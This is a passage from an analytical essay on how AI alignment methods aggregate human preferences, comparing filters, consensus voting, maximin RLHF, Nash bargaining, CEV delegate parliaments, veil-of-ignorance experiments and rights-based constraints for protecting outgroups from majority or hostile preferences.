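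Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, separates two tasks that filtering preferences could serve. One is to add up people's interests, which he thinks requires preferences that are self-interested, rational and well informed. The other is to combine their moral views, which requires impartial preferences. The wish that one's own group have more than others fails both tests, because it goes beyond the person's own interests and is not impartial.

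### Telling the preferences apart

Suppose a rater sees two answers to a question about housing and picks the one that recommends prioritizing long-standing residents. The rater may be on the waiting list, may think that people who have waited longest deserve to go first, or may dislike immigrants. The comparison is identical in all three cases, so the developer cannot tell from it which preference to remove.

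Ratings also lose the conditions that people attach to their preferences. In their study of what people want from AI, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people wanted certain behaviours on request but not by default, and wanted others never to occur. Someone might want a chatbot to help them raise money for their own church when asked, but not to favour that church when advising strangers. People cannot express this distinction between private and shared partiality by choosing between two answers.

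Even a complete description of a preference may not settle whether to remove it, because personal preferences can depend on external ones. Sobel cites a test by the philosopher Mark Overvold, under which a desire concerns a person's own welfare only if satisfying it requires that person to exist. The wish to live in a neighbourhood without outsiders passes this test and the wish that a neighbourhood have no outsiders fails it, although both require outsiders to stay away.

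Such preferences can cancel the filter's effect. Suppose policy Y would bring members of B and C into A's neighbourhood and make A's members less comfortable in their daily lives. If each member of A lost more than one unit of welfare, the total for Y would fall below 340 and X would win, even though the system counted no external preferences.

Chang criticises Dworkin for going too far the other way. Dworkin would exclude personal preferences that depend on moral views, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Taken to its conclusion, this would mean ignoring the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and discouraging them from doing it. Chang would count moral convictions when they shape what people want for themselves, but not when they concern how others should live. This rule would count the ascetic's preference, but it does not settle the neighbourhood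 case.

Developers could try to separate the preferences in three ways. The simplest is to ask people how an option would affect their own lives, ask separately which policy is best, and count only the first answer when adding up welfare. But people who know this can exaggerate the effect on themselves. Each member of A gains one unit from X. If they all claimed to gain more than two, their reported gains would exceed the 120 units that B and C lose, and X would win.

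Another approach is to infer concern weights from people's choices and subtract the part that comes from concern for others. But if the developer overestimates how much people care about outsiders, this can overstate what those people have at stake themselves. The member of A from an earlier example has an α of 0.8 and a γ of 0.2, and their utility is 1.2 higher under X. Concern for insiders adds 0.8 to that gap and concern for outsiders subtracts 0.6, so the person's own gain must be 1. If the developer wrongly puts γ at 0.6, concern for outsiders appears to subtract 1.8, and the person's own gain appears to be 2.2. If the developer makes this mistake about all of A's members, X wins.

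Developers could also screen by topic or content. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on AI alignment, proposes that AI should adapt to people's differing values only while meeting fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could teach a model to be spiteful. It warns that a less spiteful AI might be easier for others to exploit, though its view is that this risk does not outweigh the benefits.

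Topic screening needs no information about motives, but it is the method most likely to exclude legitimate grievances. Suppose members of C report that a chatbot repeats insults about them. A filter that drops every comment about other groups would drop this report along with the insults, because the report is about how another group treats theirs. Somebody must also decide what the system does on the excluded topics, and that decision may reflect the developer's own preferences.

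Asking people about their own lives is the most promising of these methods for measuring welfare, because their answers describe what the system is meant to add up. A separate question about policy can still reveal grievances, which would not be counted as welfare. Screening is more useful for blatant malice, where mistakes about motive are less likely.

Even with a perfect filter, the system chooses Y only if it has information about how much people gain or lose. In a simple majority vote, X wins even when everyone considers only their own welfare.

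## Can a different voting or bargaining rule protect outsiders?

A developer can keep everyone's preferences but change how the system combines them, so that a group cannot win just because it is large. Some rules require support from every group, some put the worst-off group first, some treat the decision as a bargain between groups, and some divide decisions among groups in proportion to their size.

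### Requiring support from every group

On Polis, an online platform for public consultation, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. Software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into opinion groups. For each statement, it then multiplies the shares of each group that agree to get a score called group-aware consensus. If no one in a group agrees with a statement, its score is zero, however popular it is in other groups.

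A simpler version scores each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) finds that this score closely tracks the product when there are two groups.

In the two-policy example, suppose that people can approve more than one policy. All of A's members approve X, and nobody else does. Everyone in B and C approves Y, and so do 30 per cent of A's members, perhaps because they care enough about outsiders. The scores depend on which groups the software finds:

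| Groups found | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 |
| A and C together, B separate | 0.86 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Everyone in one group | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Y wins if either B or C counts as a group. If neither does, the score is the overall approval rate, and X wins.

A small group with its own grievance is easier to miss. Suppose everyone in A and B approves a third policy, Z, that harms only C. If the software treats C as a separate group, Z scores zero. If it combines C's ten members with B's 30, Z scores 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The software finds groups from voting patterns, so it will miss C if C's members vote like B's on most other statements.

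Huang, Liao and colleagues used this method to write principles for a language model in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). In their study, 1,002 American adults cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI should behave, and the software found two opinion groups. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, so they would have accepted Z but not Y.

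*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The threshold is stricter than an ordinary majority, because with two groups a statement needs at least 72.3 per cent support in each. But up to 27.7 per cent of a group can still be outvoted, including the members of C if C is hidden inside B.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language. This is weak evidence for the voting rule, because the researchers did not train a model on the statements that simple majority rule would have selected from the same votes. They also removed hateful statements before the vote, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the rule works when there is hostility.

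Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social media platform X, looks for agreement across political divides without sorting people into groups first. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give the formula it uses to predict each rating:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's position × note's slant)

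The formula attributes approval to a note's slant if only one side likes the note, while approval from both sides raises the note's general appeal. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule is to publish a note only if its general appeal is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5.

A formula with a single slant captures only the main line of disagreement. If A and B are on opposite sides of it and C objects for an unrelated reason, approval from A and B can be enough despite C's objection. The same study concludes from simulations that raters can also game the algorithm by marking down helpful notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes some of the platform's defences, such as detecting cliques of people who rate together and waiting for more ratings before settling a note's status.

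When the organisers know which divisions matter, they can name the groups in advance. Konya and colleagues did this with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war that followed the attacks of 7 October 2023. They held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and then a joint one. They looked for statements with high approval in every group. A language model turned these into clearer statements, and the participants voted on them. The final statements, which included demands to world leaders, had at least 84 per cent support on each side.

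Scoring each statement by its lowest approval among the groups gave each side equal influence, even if it had fewer participants. But the participants were peacebuilders, who are probably more willing to agree than most people on either side. The researchers also found that when there are many groups, one low approval estimate for an age group or religious group can give a low score to a statement that both sides of the main conflict support. So they also accepted statements that did well under the Community Notes formula.

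A similar process can produce rules for chatbots. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch, Irwin and Ovadya (2023) report that more than 1,500 Americans helped develop guidelines on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Each run could be completed in two weeks for around $10,000, and the guidelines had strong support across demographic divides.

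Cross-group approval gives every recognised group something close to a veto, which also lets a parochial group block help for outsiders. If nobody in A approved Y, both policies would tie at zero. A faction that gets counted as several groups gains several vetoes. The product also falls as the number of groups grows. A statement with 90 per cent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four.

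People outside all the groups have no protection. If A, B and C all approve of dumping their waste in a neighbouring country, the proposal gets a perfect score of 1.

### Putting the worst-off group first

Approval votes do not show how much each group stands to gain or lose. A maximin rule uses this information to identify the worst-off group under each option, then chooses the option whose worst-off group does best.

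*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to chatbots. It shows that an ordinary reward model averages the preferences of different groups, weighting each group by its share of the data. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the worse the result can be for its members. In one test, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was ten times the size of the other, accuracy was 72 per cent for the larger group and 42 per cent for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing.

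The method does not require the developer to know which group each rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the chatbot, the method repeatedly checks which group's average reward is lowest and adjusts the chatbot to raise that average.

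The researchers tested this on a language model with seven billion parameters, using GPT-4 to play the raters. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Training method | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, one group twice as large | 57.8% | 44.0% |
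| One reward model, one group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The test used only 50 prompts, but the pattern was similar in two other pairs of groups. Maximin raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points in all three pairs compared with a single reward model trained on the most unequal data, and the larger group did slightly better too. But the groups wanted different kinds of answers, and neither cared how the other fared.

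If scores count only personal welfare, maximin chooses Y, because the lowest score is 1 under X and 4 under Y. Maximin still chooses Y when scores include the favouritism that made X win under simple addition. If everyone gives each fellow member's welfare a weight of 0.2, the members of C still have the lowest scores, with 2.8 under X and 11.2 under Y.

Maximin can fail to protect outsiders when a group is hostile to them. Suppose each member of A reports a concern weight of −0.05 for each of the 40 outsiders. The outsiders' total welfare is 40 under X and 160 under Y, so each member of A scores 5 − 2 = 3 under X and 4 − 8 = −4 under Y. The lowest score is 1 under X, for B and C, and −4 under Y, so maximin chooses X. A's members count as the worst off under Y because they resent the outsiders' welfare, even though their own lives go as well as everyone else's.

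The maximin result also does not depend on how many hostile people there are. If A had only 6 members, adding up the same scores would favour Y by 136 to 58, but maximin would still choose X. A small hostile group therefore gains more from its hostility under maximin than under addition. A developer can avoid this by applying maximin only to people's own welfare, but that requires the kind of filter that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

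Even without hostility, raters' comparisons do not show which group is worst off. They show how much better one answer is than another for a group, but adding the same number to all of that group's scores would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group. Suppose each group's less preferred policy scores 0. A then scores 1 under X and 0 under Y, while B and C score 0 under X and 3 under Y. If a chatbot recommends X with probability p and Y otherwise, A's average score is p and the others' is 3(1 − p). The lower of the two averages is highest when p is 0.75, so the chatbot would recommend X three quarters of the time. With the true welfare levels, it would always recommend Y.

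Not knowing who belongs to which group can also leave one group much worse off. *Metric Distortion under Group-Fair Objectives* (Amanatidis, Anshelevich and colleagues, 2024) represents people and options as points in space, and measures how bad an option is for a person by the distance between them. Suppose 10 people are at position 0 on a line, 90 are at 2 and 10 are at 4, and the options are at 1 and 3. The arrangement is symmetrical, so without knowing the groups there is no reason to prefer either option. But suppose the ten people at 4 form one group, and each of the other ten groups has one person at 0 and nine at 2. The worst-off group's average distance from the winning option is then 3 if the option at 1 wins, and only 1.2 if the option at 3 wins.

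Amanatidis and colleagues model each person's dissatisfaction with an option as a distance. They prove that a rule that uses every distance, but not who belongs to which group, can leave the worst-off group up to three times as dissatisfied as necessary. If the rule uses only people's rankings of the options, the best possible guarantee is a factor of five. These guarantees do not cover people who want others to do badly, because their dissatisfaction does not behave like a distance.

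Maximin can also require large sacrifices for small gains. Suppose one policy gives C's members 1 unit each and everyone else 4, while another gives everyone 1.1. Maximin chooses the second, although the total falls from 370 to 110. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) avoids this by measuring the representation of the median group instead of the worst-off one. But with three groups, the median group can be perfectly represented while C has no representation.

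### Bargaining and the fallback

The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining solution that measures how much each person would gain from an option compared with reaching no deal. It excludes any option that would leave someone worse off than no deal, then multiplies everyone's gains together for each remaining option and chooses the one with the highest product.

If A, B and C each bargain as one party and everyone gets nothing without a deal, the product is 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 for X and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for Y. The result changes if A has a good enough alternative:

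| What happens without a deal | Product for X | Product for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 0 | 5 | 64 | Y |
| A's members get 3.9, others 0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | Y |
| A's members get 3.95, others 0 | 1.05 | 0.8 | X |
| Policy X stays in force | 0 | A refuses | X |

A group that can manage well alone has little to gain from a deal, so the deal has to suit it. If X is already in force, A has no reason to accept Y, however badly X treats everyone else. The outcome also depends on who bargains. If all 100 people bargained individually, A's members would need a fallback of only about 3.34, instead of 3.93, to get X.

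One clear advantage of the rule over adding up utilities is that a group cannot win by claiming that its stakes are ten times higher. Multiplying one party's utilities by a constant multiplies every option's product by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. When everyone's fallback is zero, this also cancels the effect of favouritism in the earlier example. Caring about fellow members multiplies A's utilities by 12.8, B's by 6.8 and C's by 2.8, which raises the products for X and Y by the same factor, so Y still wins.

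Hostility still helps A, because it changes which deals A would accept. With a weight of −0.05 for each outsider, A's members score 3 under X and −4 under Y. If everyone scores zero without a deal, A refuses Y and the result is X.

Nash learning from human feedback approximates a voting rule called a maximal lottery, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Despite its name, the method is not a form of Nash bargaining. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, a maximal lottery always chooses it. In the two-policy example, that option is X.

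Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider maximal lotteries better than ordinary RLHF in one respect, which is that they choose the option a majority ranks first, when there is one. In their example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. A maximal lottery chooses blue, while Borda, the rule that RLHF resembles, chooses red. Because the minority ranks blue last and nobody ranks red last, someone who wants to protect a minority from its worst outcome may prefer red, the result that the researchers count as a failure.

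### Giving each group its share

Proportional rules suit cases where a system makes several choices, such as which ten statements to include in a list of principles. They are meant to give a group with a tenth of the people a say over about a tenth of the list.

One common standard is justified representation. If n people are choosing k statements, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement, at least one member must approve something on the final list. With 100 people and ten statements, a group needs ten members, so C just qualifies. C would no longer qualify if only five statements were chosen, because a group would then need 20 members.

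*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) shows how justified representation can conflict with cross-group approval. In its example, two groups of six people choose three of five comments. One comment is popular in the first group but has no support in the second, and another is popular in the second but has no support in the first. The other three comments are approved only by the same two people, one from each group. A rule that ranks comments by their lowest approval in either group selects these three, because each has one-sixth approval in both groups while each popular comment has none in one group. The other ten people are left without a comment they approve of. Justified representation would require selecting both popular comments.

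The standard is fairly weak, since a whole group counts as represented if one member is satisfied. Hafid and colleagues also point out that two very popular opinions might satisfy it, leaving the other five places on a list of seven unrestricted. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns every person to one of the chosen opinions, with about the same number of people assigned to each. A large enough group that agrees on an opinion must then have at least one member assigned to it.

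Hafid and colleagues compared several such rules on data from Remesh, the platform that hosted the dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. No rule was best by every measure. For lists of up to about five opinions, a version of the balanced rule that also avoids near-duplicates gave the best compromise between representation and diversity.

Proportional rules do little for outsiders when there is only one decision to make. In a single choice between X and Y, a group would have a claim only if it included all 100 people, so either choice satisfies a proportional rule. If the same decision came up ten times, a proportional system could choose X six times and Y four times. Average total welfare would then be 364, compared with 340 if the majority always won and 400 if the system always chose Y.

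These rules also apply regardless of what a group wants, so a hateful group that is large enough has the same claim to a place on the list as any other. This may be acceptable in a summary of public opinion, where readers should know that such views exist, but it is much more dangerous in a list of instructions for an AI.

### A parliament of delegates

Some people have proposed giving everyone a delegate who negotiates for them. One version is part of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. People would still disagree, so their delegates would bargain with each other over what the AI should do.

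The delegates in this parliament have to negotiate as if one vote, drawn at random, will decide everything, although the real vote does not work this way. The imaginary draw gives minorities some bargaining power. Without it, any stable majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested such a parliament in 2009 for a different purpose, to help one person decide between moral theories.

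In the two-policy example, a random draw would have a 60 per cent chance of choosing X. A's members would expect 4.6 units each (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4), and everyone else would expect 2.2. A would therefore reject Y, and B and C would reject X. All of them would accept a compromise that gave A's members 4.7 each and everyone else 2.5, for a total of 382. If no such compromise existed and the most popular option won the real vote, the result would be X.

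Cederborg (2023) argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the imaginary draw gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose one of ten delegates represents someone who wants the people represented by the other nine to suffer.

| Outcome | Value to the hostile person | Value to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 100 | −100 |
| Mild harm | 20 | −5 |
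| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw | 10 | −10 |

In a draw, the hostile delegate would vote for severe harm and the others for peace. The hostile vote has a one in ten chance of being drawn, so the draw is worth 10 to the hostile person and −10 to each of the others. Everyone does better with a guarantee of mild harm than with the draw, so all ten delegates vote for mild harm. In an ordinary majority vote, peace would have won nine to one.

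The others would give up even more to avoid a worse threat. If severe harm were worth −1,000 to each of them, they would accept any outcome no worse than −100. A small hostile minority can therefore have as much power as a larger one if it wants something terrible enough. If one delegate in 100 is hostile and severe harm is worth −1,000, the draw again gives each of the others an expected loss of about 10. Cederborg worries that a very capable AI could always think of something far worse than the harm under negotiation, so almost any lesser harm could seem worth accepting.

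The hostile person does not have to be bluffing, because the delegate faithfully represents what they want. Some hostile people might accept extra resources instead of inflicting mild harm. Their victims would then suffer less, but the system would still reward hostility, since those who wanted the worst harm could demand the most. Yudkowsky has accepted the objection and agrees that negotiations should not start from a random draw.

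### The consent rule

Cederborg traces the problem to how the parliament handles preferences about particular people. When billions of people negotiate, each person has almost no influence over which preferences about them the AI will adopt. He therefore suggests that a preference about someone should count only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it.

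In the ten-delegate case, this rule removes the hostile person's wish for severe harm. The other nine then have nothing to fear from the draw, so they have no reason to accept mild harm. The rule would also remove A's hostility under maximin and Nash bargaining, and both would choose Y again if everyone's fallback is zero.

This works like Harsanyi's filter on malice, except that the people affected can decide which preferences about them to allow. For example, someone might welcome a rival's wish to beat them at chess, which a general rule against counting wishes for others to lose would needlessly exclude.

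Much depends on what counts as concern for well-being. Someone who believes that suffering saves sinners' souls might sincerely describe punishing them as concern for their well-being. Cederborg thinks any ordinary reading of the rule would exclude this, but designers would have to write that reading into the system.

It can also be unclear whom a preference is about. If C's members want A's members to stop insulting them, that preference could be about how C's members live or about how A's members behave. On the second reading, A could refuse to let it count. Cederborg says that giving people influence over such preferences is necessary for a safe design but not sufficient.

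### Would hostile wishes survive reflection?

CEV's delegates represent what people would want after much more thought, and several replies to Cederborg rely on this. People who now call for heretics to suffer forever may be mistaken about religion, or may never have seriously considered what they are asking for. If they changed their minds, nobody in the parliament would vote for severe harm.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that a general desire to impose large costs on others is rare in humans. But wanting to harm an out-group is more common, and wanting to punish people for perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. Someone may know all the facts about a supposed wrongdoer and still think that person deserves to suffer. A few such people would be enough to cause trouble if the harm they wanted was severe.

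An explicit rule against counting hostile wishes would be more honest and easier to check than adjusting the method of reflection until no hostile wishes remained. Designers who adjusted the method this way would be deciding in advance which values people may end up with, and some people would be horrified by what had been done to their own values.

Another reply is that future minds may be capable of happiness as intense as their suffering, which would make threats less powerful. If each of the nine lost only 20 from severe harm, they would expect to lose 2 from the draw, so they would reject mild harm, from which they would lose 5. A hostile minority could then extract less, but it could still gain by being hostile.

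It may be safer to change the fallback. The designers could limit the delegates to outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if the AI had never existed. If the world without the AI would be peaceful, this rules out both kinds of harm in the ten-person case. But it also gives everyone a veto. Suppose one person would rather have no AI than one that lets heretics go unpunished, and a heretic would rather have no AI than be punished. Then no outcome is acceptable to both, and billions of people may well include such a pair. The designers could ignore vetoes based on a wish to see others punished, but that brings back the consent rule.

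None of these repairs deals with ordinary indifference. A's members can support X because they want 5 units for themselves instead of 4, without any preference about B or C. The consent rule then removes nothing, and X still has 60 of the 100 votes.

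## Should equal treatment be imposed whatever people prefer?

A developer who wants to protect B and C from indifference as well as hostility can set some rules before counting any preferences. The system could choose as if nobody knew which group they belonged to, ignore certain characteristics, or guarantee everyone a right or a minimum.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi and the economist William Vickrey each proposed judging a society by asking whether someone would choose it without knowing their place in it. Mongin (2001) reconstructs the argument in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. An observer assumes an equal chance of being each person and picks the policy with the best expected result. In the two-policy example, the observer has a 60 per cent chance of being in A. Expected welfare is 3.4 under X (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) and 4.0 under Y, so even a completely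 selfish observer chooses Y.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the original position, in which people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, they do not know anyone's social status, race, gender, abilities or psychological dispositions, including their own. Rawls thought they would accept social and economic inequalities only under certain conditions, one of which is that the inequalities are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). He measured advantage by goods such as liberties, opportunities and income, not by welfare. If the welfare figures can represent those goods, his principle works like the maximin rule and also selects Y.

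Harsanyi and Rawls disagree when a small gain for the worst-off requires a large loss for everyone else. Rawls's principle, like maximin, would give everyone 1.1 units rather than give C's members 1 and everyone else 4. Harsanyi's observer prefers the second option, which has an expected value of 3.7. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, report Harsanyi's warning that such an extreme principle could have extreme consequences, possibly even civil war. They reply that economists often use it to design taxes without extreme results, because taxes have to leave the rich a reason to keep earning. But they accept that it could lead to extremes in other areas of policy.

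Mongin finds two gaps in Harsanyi's argument. An impartial observer does not have to be ignorant of their own position, and an ignorant observer does not have to treat every position as equally likely. The second gap makes little difference here, because X is the better choice only for an observer who thinks they have more than a 75 per cent chance of being in A.

What the observer imagines becoming matters much more. In Harsanyi's mature version, the observer takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Suppose those tastes include a weight of 0.2 on each fellow member's welfare, as in the earlier example. The observer then expects 40.72 units of utility from X and 40 from Y, and chooses X. These are the totals from simple addition divided by 100, so ignorance of one's position does not by itself remove favouritism. To remove it, the observer must also set group loyalties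 aside, which requires the kind of filter Harsanyi proposed separately.

### Do people choose differently behind the veil?

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 UK residents. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density. In most of the studies, participants mistakenly believed that the other three members, who were bots, were people. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping the group, which was either to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields, or to help the most disadvantaged. In one condition, participants learned which field was theirs only after choosing, while in the control condition they knew beforehand.

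| Study | Recruits | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for choosing to help the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would change a 50-50 split to 72-28. Most participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, even though the option that collected the most trees would have given them a larger expected harvest. Their choice fits Rawls's prediction better than Harsanyi's.

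Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some participants now stood to gain by switching. In study 2, among those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 per cent of the veil group kept that choice, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the control group kept theirs.

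Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to thinking about fairness. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants explained their choices only after making them, so some may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons. The veil also had an effect when participants knew the others were bots, which is odd because bots cannot be treated unfairly in any ordinary sense. The null result in study 5 suggests that wording matters too, since only the other studies described one of the principles as helping "the players who are most disadvantaged".

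The studies' main limitation for parochial preferences is that the veil hid only which field participants would get. Participants had no nationality, religion or party at stake, so the studies show that ignorance can weaken self-interest but not that it can weaken group loyalty. Members of A already know they belong to A, so they could only imagine not knowing. In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, asking people what was morally right barely reduced their favouritism, which is a reason to doubt that an imagined veil would do much better.

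A developer can avoid relying on people's imagination by having the system calculate each policy's expected result for a randomly chosen person, using information about people's own welfare. The developer is then imposing the impartial standard rather than finding out whether people accept it.

### Characteristics a system may not use

A simpler constraint is to forbid the system from considering certain facts about people. The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) applied this to self-driving cars. If an accident is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Commission member Christoph Lütge gave human dignity as the reason in the Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

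Many people seem to want something other than equal treatment. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare. Respondents strongly preferred to spare younger people and larger groups, and weakly preferred to spare women. Preferences also varied between three broad clusters of countries. A car that followed the average answer would break the German rule whenever it used someone's age or gender.

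*Life and death decisions*, a reply to the study, argues that the study's conclusions about personal features contradict well-documented preferences for equal treatment. The format of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Someone who has to choose between a child and an older adult cannot answer that the car should ignore their ages. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that people choosing between two kidney patients express indecision when the options include something like a coin flip, though language models rarely do. A survey without such an option may therefore overstate how much people want personal features to count.

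Banning the use of a characteristic can also conflict with what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose a car can save either someone with 50 years left to live or someone with 15. An observer with an equal chance of being either person expects 25 years if the car saves the first and 7.5 if it saves the second. The observer would want the car to use age, which the German rule forbids. Both approaches are impartial, but the observer cares about the total years people live, while the rule prevents anyone's life from being ranked below someone else's.

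Germany made the ban on weighing personal characteristics law in July 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) notes that the law does not define a personal characteristic. It is unclear, for example, whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from a pedestrian who obeys the rules. The commission had prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It had also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. A manufacturer that counts only its customers' preferences could break this last rule, because customers may want the car to protect its passengers at the expense of bystanders.

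In the two-policy example, a ban on using group membership blocks X if X names A as the group that gets more. The ban might not block a policy that gives more to a particular district, even if all of A's members live there and nobody else does. So the developer has to check both which facts the system uses and who gains and loses. Checking who gains and loses may require auditors to know people's groups, even though the system is not allowed to use that information.

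### Preferences that only break ties

Developers can also let people's preferences count without letting them override a more important goal. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach to kidney exchanges, in which patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants.

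The researchers first asked 100 people which patient attributes kidney allocation should and should not take into account. Eighty answers favoured using age and 10 opposed it, although the researchers had given age as an example, which probably increased the number who mentioned it. They kept age, health-related behaviour and general health, and left out race because most participants did not consider it acceptable.

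Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients, two at a time. They chose a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker whose skin cancer was in remission in only 6.4 per cent. The researchers turned these choices into scores, but the algorithm used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that produced the same number of transplants. The participants had not said whether saving one favoured patient was better than saving two others, so the scores could not justify reducing the number of transplants.

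Even this limited use of preferences made a large difference. In five-year simulations, the standard algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients of every type. The new one matched a similar share overall, but matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. Freedman and colleagues also replaced the original scores, which ranged from 1 down to 0.003, with evenly spaced ones from 1 to 0.993. The results barely changed, so they depended mainly on the order in which the patients were ranked.

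If the system in the two-policy example had to maximise total welfare first and use preferences only to break ties, it would choose Y, because Y produces more welfare. But if two policies both produced 400 units and one favoured A, A's majority could win every such tie. These small advantages could add up over many decisions.

The researchers' method of choosing attributes also limits the protection. They excluded race because most respondents rejected it, so a population that thought race relevant could have brought it back. A ban that depends on a vote works only against prejudices that most voters reject. The German rule, by contrast, bars the use of age whatever the public thinks.

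### When rights conflict with unanimity

Rights can protect people even from unanimous preferences, but this creates a problem that Sen identified in 1970. In his example, two men might read the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. The first is a prude who would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The second would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread.

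Suppose each man has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and society must also respect any preference the men share.

| Options | Who decides | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it, or nobody does | The prude | Nobody reads it |
| Second man reads it, or nobody does | The second man | Second man reads it |
| Prude reads it, or second man does | Both agree | Prude reads it |

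Every option is worse than one of the others. If nobody reads the book, the second man's right to read it is violated. If the second man reads it, both men would prefer that the prude read it instead. But if the prude reads it, he has to do something he has a right to refuse.

This is Sen's liberal paradox, which arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, the second man would read the book, the prude would not, and nobody would object. The same problem can arise when members of A and C care about how the other group dresses or worships. A developer who guarantees people control over such choices must sometimes either reject an option that everyone prefers or let people trade their rights away.

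Chang's proposal to put unanimity first would rule out the second man reading the book, but one of the two would then lose his right, so it is a poor rule where rights are supposed to be absolute. But the paradox does not arise in the choice between X and Y, because A's members prefer X and everyone else prefers Y. A right to at least 2 units would rule out X without blocking anything everyone wanted.

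### Guaranteed minimums

A minimum of this kind is called a welfare floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe how to add one to a system that otherwise maximises a weighted sum of utilities. They prove that adding the floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it and leaving everyone else's weight unchanged.

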